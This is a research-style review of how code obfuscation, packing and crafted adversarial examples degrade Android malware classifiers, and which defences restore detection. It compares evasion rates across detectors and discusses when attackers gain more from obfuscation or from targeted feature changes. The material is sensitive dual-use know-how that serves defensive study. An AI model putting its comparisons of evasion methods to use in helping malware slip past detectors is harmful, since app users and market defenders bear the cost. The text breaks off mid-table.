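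The apps each product left unflagged before packing included some malware. This hardly matters for K7GW and ESET-NOD32, which flagged practically all of those apps after packing, so the benign ones must be among them. Microsoft's figure is less certain as a false alarm rate.

Many of the alerts identified a packer without labeling the app as malware. They had names such as "Android/Packed.Jiagu.E" or "PUA.AndroidOS.Jiagu", where PUA stands for potentially unwanted app. A labeling rule that only counts alerts gives them the same weight as an alert for a banking trojan.

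A harmless app packed with this tool would probably gain three or four alerts. If it had none before, the rules from earlier studies would handle it as follows.

| Labeling rule | Three alerts | Four alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more alerts mean malware (the DexRay study) | Malware | Malware |
| Four or more mean malware, none means benign (the twelve-detector study) | Discarded | Malware |
| Seven or more mean malware, none means benign (the persistence study) | Discarded | Discarded |

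None of these rules would label the app benign. Daoudi and colleagues, who tested DexRay, also counted an app as benign only if no product on VirusTotal had flagged it. Packed legitimate apps could therefore disappear from the benign class even when researchers collect them in realistic numbers. This is an inference from one packer and the published rules, and none of the three studies reports how many packed apps it excluded.

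In the invented market, 25 of every 100 benign apps are packed. If alerts removed 20 of those 25, only 5 of the remaining 80 benign apps, or about 6%, would be packed. Malware in the training set would then be packed 9.6 times as often as benign apps, compared with 2.4 times in the market.

The labels also miss packed malware, which has the opposite effect. After packing, Tencent's product lost 99.3% of its malware detections, AegisLab 98.0% and Avast-Mobile 92.7%, in each case far more than after re-signing. Packed malware can therefore get about as many alerts as packed benign apps, which makes the number of alerts a poor label for a packed app. The shortcut in the final training set becomes stronger or weaker depending on which group the rule discards more often.

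The corresponding Windows test gave more extreme results. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs for each packer to VirusTotal and looked at six products that used machine learning on static features. Depending on the product and packer, between 67% and 92% of the benign programs triggered an alert. With the packer PELock, one product flagged 81.7% of the malware and 81.5% of the benign programs, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling them apart. Fleshman and colleagues did not see this in the commercial products they tested, but they had deliberately avoided products advertised as mainly using machine learning, and they used only UPX.

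Classifiers trained on such verdicts learn the same error, and Aghakhani and colleagues warn of an endless loop if those classifiers help label the next dataset. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) deliberately had benign Android apps mislabeled as malware and found that making such apps 1% of the training set could lower a detector's performance by 15% at low false positive rates. Labeling errors caused by packing aren't designed to do damage, but they all fall on apps with similar loaders, which makes the wrong pattern easy to learn.

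### When packing is real evidence

A classifier can be right to give packing some weight. Packing multiplies the odds that an app is malware by m / b, the rate of packing in malware divided by the rate in benign apps. If 1% of apps are malware, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a packed app is more likely to be malware than benign only if packing is more than 99 times as common in malware as in benign apps.

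Packing can be strong evidence of malware. Suppose that in another hypothetical market, 1% of apps are malware, and 15% of malware is packed but only 0.1% of benign apps are. Packing is then 150 times as common in malware as in benign apps, and a packed app has a 0.60 probability of being malware. Google Play may resemble this market, in which case it would make sense for a detector there to send every packed app for closer inspection.

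In the market where 25% of benign apps were packed, the ratio was only 2.4. On Windows it may be close to 1. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a survey of three million software downloads in 2014 that found known packers in 58% of malicious and 54% of benign files. At those rates, knowing that a file is packed barely changes the probability that it is malicious.

The main problem with the shortcut is therefore that a classifier applies one learned weight everywhere. A weight that suits Google Play produces mass false alarms in a Chinese app store, and it becomes wrong on Google Play too if more legitimate developers start packing their apps. A detector should learn the weight from the market where it will run, which requires reliable labels for that market's packed apps.

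Which packer an app uses can be better evidence of malice than the fact that it is packed. The same survey found that some packers occurred only in malware. But malware authors can easily replace these packers, so this evidence is likely to become outdated quickly.

### What balancing costs

Balancing the training data means giving both classes the same mix of packing or obfuscation, so that its presence no longer helps predict the label. This worked for the packers that Aghakhani and colleagues included. False alarms on benign programs packed in the lab fell from 99.8% to 16.0% as the share of packed programs in the benign half of the training data rose from 0% to 100%.

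On programs collected in the wild, the same change raised the false alarm rate on unpacked benign programs from 3.2% to 16.2%, and the classifier missed slightly more malware. This is a serious drawback, but it applies to the extreme case where the training set contained no unpacked benign programs, and no one would need to train a detector that way.

Another classifier was trained on a more sensible mix, with equal numbers of packed and unpacked benign programs and the packed ones spread over the same packers as the malware. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of benign programs and missed 5.3% of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues call these error rates relatively low, which is fair for packed files. But if only 1% of programs were malicious, about 9% of the flagged programs would be malware. Balancing the training data removes a bad reason for flagging programs, but it can't restore the information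 that packing hides.

On Android, detection seems to suffer less when obfuscation leaves the code in the DEX file. DexRay recovered after training on obfuscated apps of both classes, and its detection of the original malware fell by only one point. But that study used the same obfuscator for training and testing, which the Windows tests with a withheld packer suggest is the easy case. *DaDiDroid* (2019) describes a detector based on graphs of API calls that reached 91% accuracy after training only on obfuscated apps. Neither result covers packing.

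Adding only obfuscated malware to the training data takes less work than adding obfuscated benign apps as well, but it is riskier. Bacci and colleagues did this in a 2018 Android study and restored much of the lost detection. Aghakhani and colleagues doubt the result because, without obfuscated benign apps, the classifier may have learned only to detect obfuscation. A test on obfuscated benign apps would have shown whether it had.

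## When does ordinary obfuscation do better than crafted adversarial examples?

Ordinary obfuscation does better when a malware author doesn't know which detector will scan the app, or has to get past many detectors at once. Against a known research classifier, crafted adversarial examples usually do better, often by a wide margin. Obfuscation takes less effort, but nobody seems to have measured whether it also gets more real malware past deployed detectors.

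### What a crafted example costs

In the 2018 study *Android HIV*, Chen and colleagues crafted changes to 1,000 malware samples to evade Drebin and MaMaDroid. The best-informed attacker cut Drebin's detection rate from 97% to 1% and MaMaDroid's from 96% to 1%. Less-informed attackers were less successful.

In all the scenarios, the attacker knows which features the detector uses. Some attackers also have the detector's training apps, can submit files and see the verdicts, or both. None can see the model itself. They train a substitute neural network, use it to choose which features to change, and rely on the same changes fooling the real detector.

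The table shows how much malware evaded the version of MaMaDroid that uses a random forest. C&W and JSMA are methods of choosing the changes, both originally developed for images. C&W looks for the smallest total change that evades the detector, while JSMA repeatedly changes the most influential feature.

| What the attacker has | Evasion with C&W | Evasion with JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 4% |
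| Feature list only | 56% | 62% |
| Feature list and training apps | 58% | 80% |
| Feature list and verdicts | 99% | 72% |
| All three | 99% | 89% |

Access to verdicts helped C&W most, while access to training apps helped JSMA most. For Drebin, the evasion rate was 60% with the feature list alone and 99% with the feature list, verdicts and training apps, when the attack added an average of 3.5 features per app.

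Changes designed to fool a substitute model can also fail on the real detector. When Chen and colleagues allowed changes only to the 104 features for Android's own permissions, 91% of the altered malware fooled the substitute but only 9% fooled Drebin. With 1,450 permission features, including permissions that app developers had defined, the figures were 97.7% and 74%.

Ordinary obfuscation needs none of this information. The malware author chooses a tool and its settings and applies them to every sample. A crafted attack takes work to set up, because the attacker needs apps to train the substitute model. For the scenarios without the original training data, Chen and colleagues used 10,439 other apps. A program then made the changes automatically, so each additional sample took little human work.

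It is harder to compare how well the two methods work when reused against other detectors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, assumed an attacker who fully understood one detector but did not know the training data or inner workings of the others. Their altered samples lowered the detection rates of four research detectors by 91.75% on average. How well a change worked against another detector depended on how much the two detectors relied on the same features.

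The samples also evaded an average of 36.69 of 60 VirusTotal products, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many products missed the originals. In the paper's introductory example, 28 of 67 products missed the original malware and 34 missed the altered version.

Obfuscation and crafted changes can both break an app. Obfuscators often do, as the tests on commercial products showed, while crafted changes mostly add things the app never uses. All the apps that Chen and colleagues altered still installed and launched, but the researchers did not confirm that the malicious functions still worked. Doan and colleagues ran altered and original malware in an emulator with random input, and over 95% of the altered samples kept their original behavior.

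| Cost | Ordinary obfuscation | Crafted example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the detector | None | At least the kinds of feature it reads |
| Queries to the detector | None | Optional, but they can raise success a lot |
| Effort | Choosing a tool and settings | Collecting apps and training a substitute, then little per sample |
| Reuse across detectors | Affects any detector that reads the changed features | Works best if the detectors depend on the same features |
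| Risk of breaking the app | Varies greatly between tools | Low for additions, high for removals |

### From a feature vector to a working app

Crafted changes look easier to make than they are when researchers alter only the numbers that the model receives. Unlike an image's pixels, an app's features are computed from its files, and there is no general way to work back from the features to the files. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), software has "no clear inverse mapping to the feature space".

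The invented SMS fraud app, which scores 3.0 against a threshold of 1.5, shows the difference. On paper, an attacker could add two features with weights of −0.9 each and lower the score to 1.2. In the app, each feature needs a real manifest entry or real code, which may bring other features with it. If the added code uses reflection (0.3) and another call with a weight of 0.2, the score is 1.7 and the classifier still flags the app. For a linear classifier, the new score is

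f(x) + w · δ + w · η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is whatever came with it. A test that alters only the feature vector assumes that η is zero.

The same paper lists four constraints on changes to real software: which transformations are available, whether the program keeps its meaning, whether the change survives preprocessing, and whether the result is plausible. Demontis and colleagues give Android examples of the first three. Adding features is fairly safe, but the attacker can't remove a permission that the malware needs, and hiding an API call may add other suspicious calls. Android also closes an app if an API call receives a value of the wrong type, so a careless edit can make the sample useless. An extractor that reads only reachable code discards features placed in methods that never run.

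The MaMaDroid attack was less effective under these constraints. Its most successful version exploited the way MaMaDroid recognizes Android's own code by name. Chen and colleagues concede that checking names against a list of genuine Android classes would stop most of the changes this version makes. When they allowed only genuine system calls, the highest evasion rate against the random forest fell from 99% to 59%, and the attack added 2,021 calls per app on average. They argue that the number hardly matters because a program inserts the calls. Automation does save effort, but an analyst can easily notice thousands of calls that do nothing.

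Obfuscators have an advantage over crafted adversarial examples because they are already built to modify real apps, though the modified apps sometimes break. Their output is also plausible, since honest developers use the same tools. But an obfuscator changes whatever its settings cover, and the classifier may give those features little weight.

### Both methods on the same detectors

Few studies seem to test both ordinary obfuscation and crafted adversarial examples on the same Android detectors. Gao and colleagues did so in their study of twelve detectors, and three other studies give figures that can be compared, although none of the comparisons is quite fair.

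In the DexGuard experiment described earlier, the detection rate never fell below 90% at a false positive rate of 1%. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the same classifiers. Changing two features lowered standard Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while the version with limited weights took fifteen changes to fall to the same rate. The researchers call this an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give 7.5.

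The simulated attacker changed feature vectors, while DexGuard produced real files. Demontis and colleagues treat an attacker with full knowledge of the model as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. A weaker attacker, who could only make malware resemble benign apps in a separate collection, needed more changes to evade detection. After enough changes, the vectors of malware and benign apps became so similar that no learning method could have separated them well. The comparison omits packers, the strongest form of ordinary obfuscation, because they can defeat static analysis completely.

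Liu and colleagues tested ten of their twelve detectors with JSMA, using a substitute model trained on the original training apps. They left out the other two because these read only part of a long input and are easy to evade without any calculation. They also changed features at random for comparison. In the table, the two middle columns give each detector's F-score before obfuscation and after the most harmful of the four kinds of obfuscation. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

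| Detector | F-score, no obfuscation | Lowest F-score after obfuscation | Crafted changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.732 | 0.701 | 100% | 23.7% |
| Kim et al. | 0.795 | 0.611 | 100% | 0% |
| Xmal | 0.727 | 0.727 | 100% | 14.2% |
| RAMDA | 0.635 | 0.635 | 93.1% | 30.0% |
| HinDroid | 0.750 | 0.735 | 100% | 6.8% |
| MalScan | 0.675 | 0.675 | 100% | 78.8% |
| HomDroid | 0.729 | 0.706 | 97.9% | 30.3% |
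| SDAC | 0.563 | 0.495 | 100% | 14.6% |
| MaMaDroid | 0.653 | 0.150 | 97.2% | 18.7% |
| MSDroid | 0.672 | 0.356 | 100% | 2.2% |

F-scores and success rates are different measures, but a detector that crafted changes evade every time has an F-score of 0 on the altered malware. On this evidence, crafted changes were more effective than all four kinds of obfuscation against each of the ten detectors. Only MaMaDroid did nearly as badly under obfuscation. Crafted changes succeeded 98.8% of the time on average, compared with about 22% for random changes.

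Random changes are a poor model of obfuscation. They never fooled the detector by Kim et al., although encryption harmed it considerably. No kind of obfuscation harmed MalScan, but random changes usually fooled it.

Build failures also affected only the obfuscation half of this test. The obfuscator had to rebuild real apps and often failed, while the crafted changes were edits to feature vectors, though Liu and colleagues allowed only edits that should be possible in a working APK. Crafted changes would probably succeed less often in real apps, but the gap is so large for detectors such as Xmal that they would probably still do better than obfuscation.

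Doan and colleagues' results depend more on the detector. They trained a generator to add or remove permissions and intents, using only the verdicts of their permission-and-intent classifier. They then tested the altered malware on that classifier and several others, including two earlier detectors they rebuilt. The table gives the percentage of malware detected. "Mixed obfuscation" means renaming, code changes and encryption together, without reflection.

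| Detector | Reads | Original | Mixed obfuscation | Crafted manifest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission-and-intent classifier | Manifest | 97.89 | 97.68 | 4.65 |
| Image classifier | Bytes of the DEX file | 97.18 | 98.23 | 97.93 |
| API classifier | Sequences of API calls | 92.47 | 94.99 | 95.81 |
| X. Li et al. | Bytes and code | 98.56 | 70.01 | 97.75 |
| Chimera | Manifest, bytes, system calls | 93.24 | 61.74 | 90.89 |
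| DMLDroid | Manifest, bytes, API calls | 98.32 | 99.12 | 99.53 |

Obfuscation was far more effective than crafted changes against X. Li et al. and Chimera, while crafted changes were far more effective against the manifest classifier. But the crafted changes did not target the other detectors, and X. Li et al. doesn't read permissions or intents, so those changes could hardly affect it. The result therefore shows that obfuscation can beat a crafted change aimed at a different detector, but not how either detector would perform against a change designed for it. The same limit applies to DMLDroid's high score.

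The crafted changes did evade some other models that shared features with the target. Doan and colleagues combined the manifest and image classifiers in five ways, and the combinations detected between 0.9% and 39% of the altered malware. Adding the image classifier did not protect models that still gave the manifest a lot of weight.

None of the three studies reports testing both obfuscated and adversarially crafted versions of the same malware, or compares the methods at equal effort.

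### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A gradient shows how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in each feature, so an attacker can use it to find the changes that help most. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, the gradient is the list of weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues state their argument against gradient-based attacks in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), these researchers, who came from industry and academia, could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

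*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers can't see inside a deployed model and that outsiders usually can't query a network intrusion detector. The most practical attacks are therefore simple changes made blindly, which require neither kind of access. Ordinary obfuscation is also a simple change that can be made without access to the detector.

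The researchers found no examples, but they could have missed some, since a crafted sample that works looks benign to the detector and its author has no reason to explain the method. Collections of reported attacks may instead overcount real ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public catalogue run by the research organization MITRE. One category consists of attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on production systems, and it is unclear who would want to do the same in real life.

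The reasons given for network intrusion detection apply less well to Android. Anyone can submit an app to VirusTotal and see the verdicts of dozens of products. Any attacker who owns a phone also has access to a classifier that runs on the phone, as Arp and colleagues intended for Drebin. But an app store can keep its classifier private and reveal little more than whether it accepted an app, which makes queries slower and less informative.

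An attacker also doesn't need gradients to craft adversarial changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who tries random modifications and keeps the best one at each step. This takes more attempts than using gradients but needs only feedback from a detector. Whether malware authors use such feedback therefore matters more than whether they compute gradients, and searching for gradient attacks can't show whether they use it.

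Malware authors' use of obfuscation doesn't show that it works against learned classifiers, since they may use it only to slow down human analysts or defeat signatures.

### Conditions that favor each

Crafted changes have their clearest advantage against the detectors that resist obfuscation best. Suppose a classifier reads only the permissions and intent filters in the manifest and gives the fraud app a score of 2.0, above the threshold of 1.5. Encryption, reflection and packing leave the score at 2.0, but adding one manifest entry with a weight of −0.6 lowers it to 1.4. Doan and colleagues saw a similar result with the manifest classifier they tested. Obfuscation also did not weaken Xmal or RAMDA, but both failed almost completely against crafted changes.

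Crafted changes are also better when obfuscation would add suspicious features, because a malware author who can't query the detector won't know that the score has risen. Crafted attacks add features that lower the score, even if those features look suspicious to a person. In the attack on Drebin, 3.38 of the 3.5 features added per app were calls from the sets that Drebin treats as suspicious or protected by a permission. Those particular calls presumably worked because they were more common in the benign training apps.

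The advantages of crafted adversarial examples depend on the attacker knowing the features and, preferably, seeing verdicts or having similar training data. They are greatest against one important target that stays the same for a while. If the defender retrains the classifier on other apps, the attacker may have to repeat some of the work, because the most useful changes to an app depend on the learned weights.

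Obfuscation is the better choice when the malware author knows little about the detectors and has many of them to evade. It is most effective against classifiers that depend on raw bytes, opcode order or links between methods. For example, an attacker would have gained little from using a more elaborate method against DexRay when it was trained only on original apps. Packing has a similar effect on any classifier that relies mainly on the DEX file.

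Packing is riskier for malware authors where few honest developers use it, as on Google Play. A defender there can send every packed app for dynamic analysis, as Demontis and colleagues recommend for apps that load hidden code. An adversarial example that only adds a few manifest entries would not trigger that check.

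## What restores detection once apps are obfuscated or packed?

If an app's code is still in the DEX file, a classifier can recover much of the lost detection by using features that obfuscation doesn't change, or by training on obfuscated apps. Detection is harder to restore for packed apps because the unpackers researchers tested in 2025 failed on most of them. Running the app avoids both problems, but it takes longer, raised more false alarms in the best-documented test, and doesn't work on apps that shut down under observation.

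### Features chosen to survive

*DroidSieve* (Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues, 2017) presents a static detector that reads the usual permissions, intents, API calls and strings, and also searches the rest of the APK for traces left by hiding or repackaging code. One such trace is a certificate created shortly before the app was signed, which suggests an automatic repackaging tool. Another is a component whose name doesn't match the app's package name, as happens when someone adds a malicious service to another developer's app. The detector also checks for files whose contents don't match their extension, such as a program stored as an image. If it finds a second APK hidden inside the first, it extracts the same features from that one too.

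The learning method is Extra Trees, a close relative of the random forest. It keeps only features of above-average importance, which cut one set from 22,584 features to 859.

The strongest evidence for DroidSieve comes from PRAGuard, the DexGuard-obfuscated collection. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues trained on 1,260 malware samples and 8,041 benign apps, then tested on obfuscated versions of the same 1,260 samples. DroidSieve detected 92.38% of them, while a random forest using Drebin's features detected none. With a larger set of training malware, DroidSieve detected 100% and the random forest 11%.

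This test was easier than it sounds, because the training set contained the original of every test sample. It also couldn't measure false positives, because all the benign apps were used for training. In a separate test with a third of the apps held out, DroidSieve flagged no benign apps, but the researchers hadn't obfuscated any of them.

The result for Drebin's features is also inconsistent with the DexGuard test by Demontis and colleagues, in which Drebin still detected most of the malware. The two tests used different learning methods, DexGuard settings and training apps, so the gap between 0% and 92.38% probably overstates DroidSieve's advantage.

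Some of DroidSieve's new features may not age well. The table shows how often a service's name didn't match its app's package name.

| Collection | Type | Apps with a mismatched service |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin | Benign | 4.6% |
| McAfee, apps from 2012 to 2016 | Benign | 43.4% |
| Marvin | Malware | 35.3% |
| Drebin | Malware | 54.2% |
| MalGenome | Malware | 72.6% |

The feature separates Marvin's malware from its benign apps very well, but it is more common in McAfee's benign apps than in Marvin's malware. Benign apps often include services from third-party libraries, which would explain why the feature is so common in McAfee's.

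The certificate feature became by far the most important one when Suarez-Tangil and colleagues trained on PRAGuard, with an importance of 0.181 compared with 0.012 for the original malware. They attribute this to malware authors who use automatic repackaging tools. But building PRAGuard required signing every obfuscated sample again, so the classifier may have learned to recognize that signing procedure.

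RevealDroid, presented in *Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016), uses a narrower set of features, all from code: API calls, reflection and native libraries. It also tries to work out which method an app calls through reflection, whereas DroidSieve records only that the app uses reflection.

DroidSieve and RevealDroid rely on different parts of an app surviving obfuscation. DroidSieve relies heavily on the manifest, which Android must be able to read, and on traces left by careless authors. RevealDroid assumes that malware still has to call Android's functions, and looks for those calls where obfuscators put them. It is weak against encrypted method names, which are the main reason another tool could not trace most reflective calls in malware. In the invented SMS fraud app, RevealDroid could miss the call that sends messages,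 while DroidSieve would still have the SMS permission.

Garcia and colleagues report 98% accuracy for RevealDroid on more than 54,000 apps. In the independent persistence study, obfuscation hardly affected RevealDroid, but the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of benign apps and was less accurate to begin with than the study's own combination of features. Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DWFS-Obfuscation*, call the obfuscation techniques in RevealDroid's original tests relatively simple. Neither the persistence study nor the twelve-detector comparison retested DroidSieve.

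*Obfuscation-Resilient Android Malware Analysis Based on Complementary Features* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents CorDroid, which combines two models to pair kinds of evidence that fail under different obfuscation techniques, as API calls and opcodes did in the persistence study. DMLDroid applies the same idea to three kinds of input. Combining evidence doesn't help when one transformation removes all of it at once, as packing does if every model reads the DEX file. The two independent comparisons above didn't include CorDroid either.

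Wei and colleagues choose the features automatically. They train one random forest on unobfuscated apps and another for each obfuscation technique, then score each feature f as

S(f) = (1 − βᾱ) · I(f) − βᾱ · ΔI(f),

where I(f) is the feature's importance on unobfuscated apps, ΔI(f) is the average change in importance under obfuscation, and β is a constant. Techniques that cost more accuracy count for more in that average. The researchers describe ᾱ as a measure of how much obfuscation harms accuracy overall, so that a larger loss gives stability more weight. But their algorithm first rescales the individual losses to add up to 1, and the mean of m such numbers is always 1/m. As written, the balance between importance and stability therefore depends only on β and the number of techniques.

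Wei and colleagues tested the method on 8,664 malware samples from eight families and 44,940 variants made with Obfuscapk. The F-score was about 95.5% on the original samples and 92.3% on the obfuscated ones. The test included no benign apps, so these scores measure how well the method sorts malware into families, not how well it detects malware. With one of the models, each family's scores are identical to two decimal places across encryption, renaming, reflection and simple repackaging. Wei and colleagues suggest that they drew the samples for each technique independently and that the features hardly changed. Independent samples would normally give slightly different scores, so an error in the test seems more likely.

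### Training on obfuscated apps

A classifier trained on obfuscated malware may recognize more of it later. Bacci, Bartoli and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Code Obfuscation on Android Malware Detection* (2018), using 3,500 benign apps from Google Play and 3,500 malware samples from the Drebin collection. They applied eight changes to every malware sample, including renaming, string encoding, call indirection, reordering and junk code. Their static detector counts sequences of three opcodes, which these changes badly disrupt. Their dynamic detector counts sequences of three system calls, the requests that a running app makes to the operating system.

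| Detector | Malware used in training | Benign apps wrongly flagged | Original malware missed | Obfuscated malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Originals only | 3.7% | 2.6% | 89.8% |
| Static | Half originals, half obfuscated | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Dynamic | Originals only | 9.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Dynamic | Half originals, half obfuscated | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

After retraining, the static detector missed almost no obfuscated malware. Bacci and colleagues conclude that sequences of opcodes capture the essence of malware, provided that the training data includes obfuscated samples. Aghakhani and colleagues questioned whether the detector had instead learned to recognize obfuscation, and the figures fit that explanation at least as well. The retrained detector missed fewer obfuscated samples than originals, and its false alarms on ordinary benign apps nearly doubled.

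DexRay's recovery after training on both malicious and benign obfuscated apps is better evidence, but that test also used a single tool. Whether the gain carries over to a tool missing from the training data still seems to be an open question on Android. The closest evidence is the Windows test that withheld a packer from training, where false alarms rose sharply for some packers but not others.

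Results from one Android obfuscation tool may also not carry over to another. Obfuscapk's reflection hides far fewer API calls than DroidChameleon's, so a classifier trained on Obfuscapk's output could still rely on calls that DroidChameleon would hide. A convincing test would train on the output of several tools, test on the output of another, and report false alarms on benign apps processed with the withheld tool.

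### Undoing the obfuscation first

A deobfuscator tries to restore readable code before the classifier sees it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested two, Simplify and DeGuard, in *An Empirical Study of Code Deobfuscations on Detecting Obfuscated Android Piggybacked Apps*. Simplify runs an app's bytecode in a simulated Android environment, works out what the code computes, and replaces it with simpler code. DeGuard uses a statistical model of unobfuscated apps to guess the original names of classes and methods.

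The researchers started with 1,399 piggybacked apps, which are benign apps with malicious code added by someone else. They obfuscated them with ten AVPASS techniques, producing 11,729 apps, from which Simplify produced 11,378 deobfuscated versions. They used DeGuard on just 50 apps per technique because it works only through a website. They then scanned the results with VirusTotal, Drebin and CSBD, a classifier based on short blocks of instructions.

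Each cell in the table gives the detection figure in percent after obfuscation, then after Simplify, then after DeGuard.

| Obfuscation | VirusTotal | Drebin | CSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 54.7 / 75.9 / 66.6 | 82.8 / 77.9 / 52.9 | 37.6 / 43.4 / 66.6 |
| Inserted API calls | 70.9 / 77.0 / 73.9 | 77.5 / 77.9 / 52.9 | 44.9 / 43.2 / 0.0 |
| Junk code | 51.9 / 59.0 / failed | 33.3 / 63.3 / failed | 13.0 / 33.0 / failed |
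| Class renaming | 89.4 / 70.2 / 49.7 | 72.3 / 79.0 / 50.9 | 34.1 / 65.5 / 25.5 |
| String encryption | 101.7 / 72.7 / 88.9 | 77.6 / 78.4 / 60.7 | 51.6 / 47.9 / 12.0 |

Zhang and colleagues call these figures precision, but all the apps they scanned appear to be malware, which would make precision 100% every time. The figures for Drebin and CSBD are more likely the share of malware detected. The VirusTotal figures seem to compare the number of alerts with the number for the original app, which would explain how one can exceed 100%.

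Simplify helped most against junk code and reflection. It nearly doubled Drebin's result on apps with junk code, although AVPASS could add junk code to only 444 of the 1,399 apps. For eight of the ten techniques, Simplify changed Drebin's result by less than five points, and usually by less than one. It lowered VirusTotal's result for six techniques. DeGuard lowered Drebin's result for all nine techniques it could handle, but the comparison is weak because the figures before and after cover different sets of apps.

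Deobfuscation can lower detection because it doesn't restore the original app. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tools add "noise", and that replacing strange names with ordinary ones can make malware look less suspicious. Rebuilding the APK may also cause some of the drop, as it did for commercial products in the test by Hammad and colleagues. The 2020 study doesn't control for this.

The researchers also didn't test deobfuscating both the training apps, malicious and benign, and the test apps, which is probably the best way to use a deobfuscator. They trained Drebin and CSBD on untouched apps, so the classifiers couldn't learn what the tool's output normally looks like. Both were also trained on the original versions of the test malware, so even the figures after obfuscation are probably too high for new malware.

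### Unpacking

An unpacker runs a packed app and copies its code from memory once the packer has restored it. In principle, a static classifier can then read the API calls and strings as usual, but packers check for unpackers. Asghari and Zhao found that apps packed with Ijiami checked for files and package names belonging to four unpackers.

| Unpacker | Test apps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Youpk | 120 packed with Ijiami | No code from 86%; the rest incomplete or dependent on native code |
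| DexHunter | 20 with various packers | Failed on all |
| BlackDex | The same 20 | Often crashed |

Two other tools, frida-dexdump and KissKiss, failed because the packers detected them. The study gives a rate only for Ijiami, a favorable case because Youpk's developers claim to support it. The other 20 apps are too few to compare packers.

Asghari and Zhao also object that an unpacked app usually can't run again. That matters to an analyst who wants to observe the app running, but a static classifier needs only the code, so even the incomplete code from about 17 of the 120 Ijiami apps might be useful. The study didn't test a classifier on that code.

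Purifire, their own tool, leaves the app packed and hides the analysis tools from it. It runs in the phone's operating system kernel, where it changes the results of the app's checks for those tools. Of their 12,341 apps, 2,340 had crashed or stopped at launch under Frida, a standard tool for observing running apps. Purifire made Frida work on 662 of these (28%). The rate was 28% for packed apps (448 of 1,602) and 29% for unpacked ones (214 of 738).

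The successes include 161 apps with the Jiagu packer, 149 with versions of SecNeo, 40 with Yidun, 22 with Ijiami and 20 with Tencent's packer. The study doesn't report how many apps with each packer Purifire failed on, so these counts don't show which packer is easiest to deal with. Purifire needs handwritten rules for each packer version. With Purifire, a tool that looks for apps collecting device identifiers found 131,173 unique cases, up from 79,260. This clearly lets an analyst see more, but the study didn't measure malware detection.

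### Watching the app run

Renaming and junk code change an app's files but hardly change its requests to the operating system. This is why the dynamic detector that Bacci and colleagues tested missed only 7.5% of the obfuscated malware, compared with 5.8% of the originals. They ran each app on a real phone for at most a minute while a program tapped the screen at random.

Two features of the test make the result look better than it would be in use. None of the eight changes was packing, and none made the app check whether it was being observed. Bacci and colleagues also recorded ten runs of each app and write that they distributed runs of the same app randomly between the training and test sets. If so, the detector was trained on other runs of the apps it was tested on. It still flagged almost 10% of the benign apps, which they attribute to random variation between runs.

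DroidCat, a dynamic classifier from 2019, records method calls and the intents that an app's components send each other. It records the method a reflective call reaches, so reflection doesn't hide the call. It doesn't use permissions, resources or system calls. DroidCat has to insert its own code into the APK to make these recordings, and apps that check for tampering may react.

Suo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools*, tested DroidCat and five other tools on apps that AndroZoo collected after 2020. They measured code coverage, the share of an app's instructions that run during a test. An app that detects an emulator and shuts down has low coverage, and its malicious code may never run. The researchers could insert the code that measures coverage into only 81.4% of the 1,984 apps, and insertion failed more often on malware (23.5%) than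 on benign apps (13.7%).

The researchers ran the remaining 1,615 apps in an emulator with 50,000 random inputs, three times with each tool and three times with none. They set up the emulator to trigger as many of the apps' defenses as possible. No tool raised coverage. On malware, DroidCat and DroidDissector lowered it the least, and only slightly. The researchers compared each app with its untreated version on a scale where −1 means coverage always fell and 0 means rises and falls balanced out. On malware, DroidDissector scored −0.27, DroidCat −0.58 and the oldest tool, APIMonitor, −0.99.

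The study is limited evidence against DroidCat because it didn't test classification. The researchers expected a tool's changes to an app to disable some of the app's defenses, but DroidCat is meant to record behavior and classify apps. They also counted every crash or failed installation as zero coverage. A classifier can succeed with low coverage if the malicious code runs early.

The time required is a more certain drawback. The experiment took three months on four desktop computers. With 21 runs for each of the 1,615 apps, that is at most about 15 minutes of computer time per run, and some of that probably went into preparation. By comparison, the phone test by Bacci and colleagues took one minute per run, and DroidSieve extracts its features in a median of 2.53 seconds on one processor core.

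A detector can't treat an app as suspicious just because it stops running under observation. Asghari and Zhao found that 28% of the apps from a Chinese store and 8% of those from an international one interfered with Frida, and banks and game companies have legitimate reasons to do this.

### What a market or vendor can combine

An app market can run a fast static classifier on every app and save dynamic analysis for apps that need it. The false positive rate then depends mainly on how the market combines the two verdicts. The table applies published error rates to the invented market from earlier, with 1,000 malicious and 99,000 benign apps. The static classifier is the combined detector from the persistence study, which detected 88.9% of obfuscated malware and wrongly flagged 4.4% of obfuscated benign apps. The dynamic classifier is the detector by Bacci and colleagues, trained on original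 malware only.

| Rule for flagging an app | Malware flagged | Benign apps flagged | Share of flagged apps that are malware | Phone time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier flags it | 889 | 4,356 | 17% | None |
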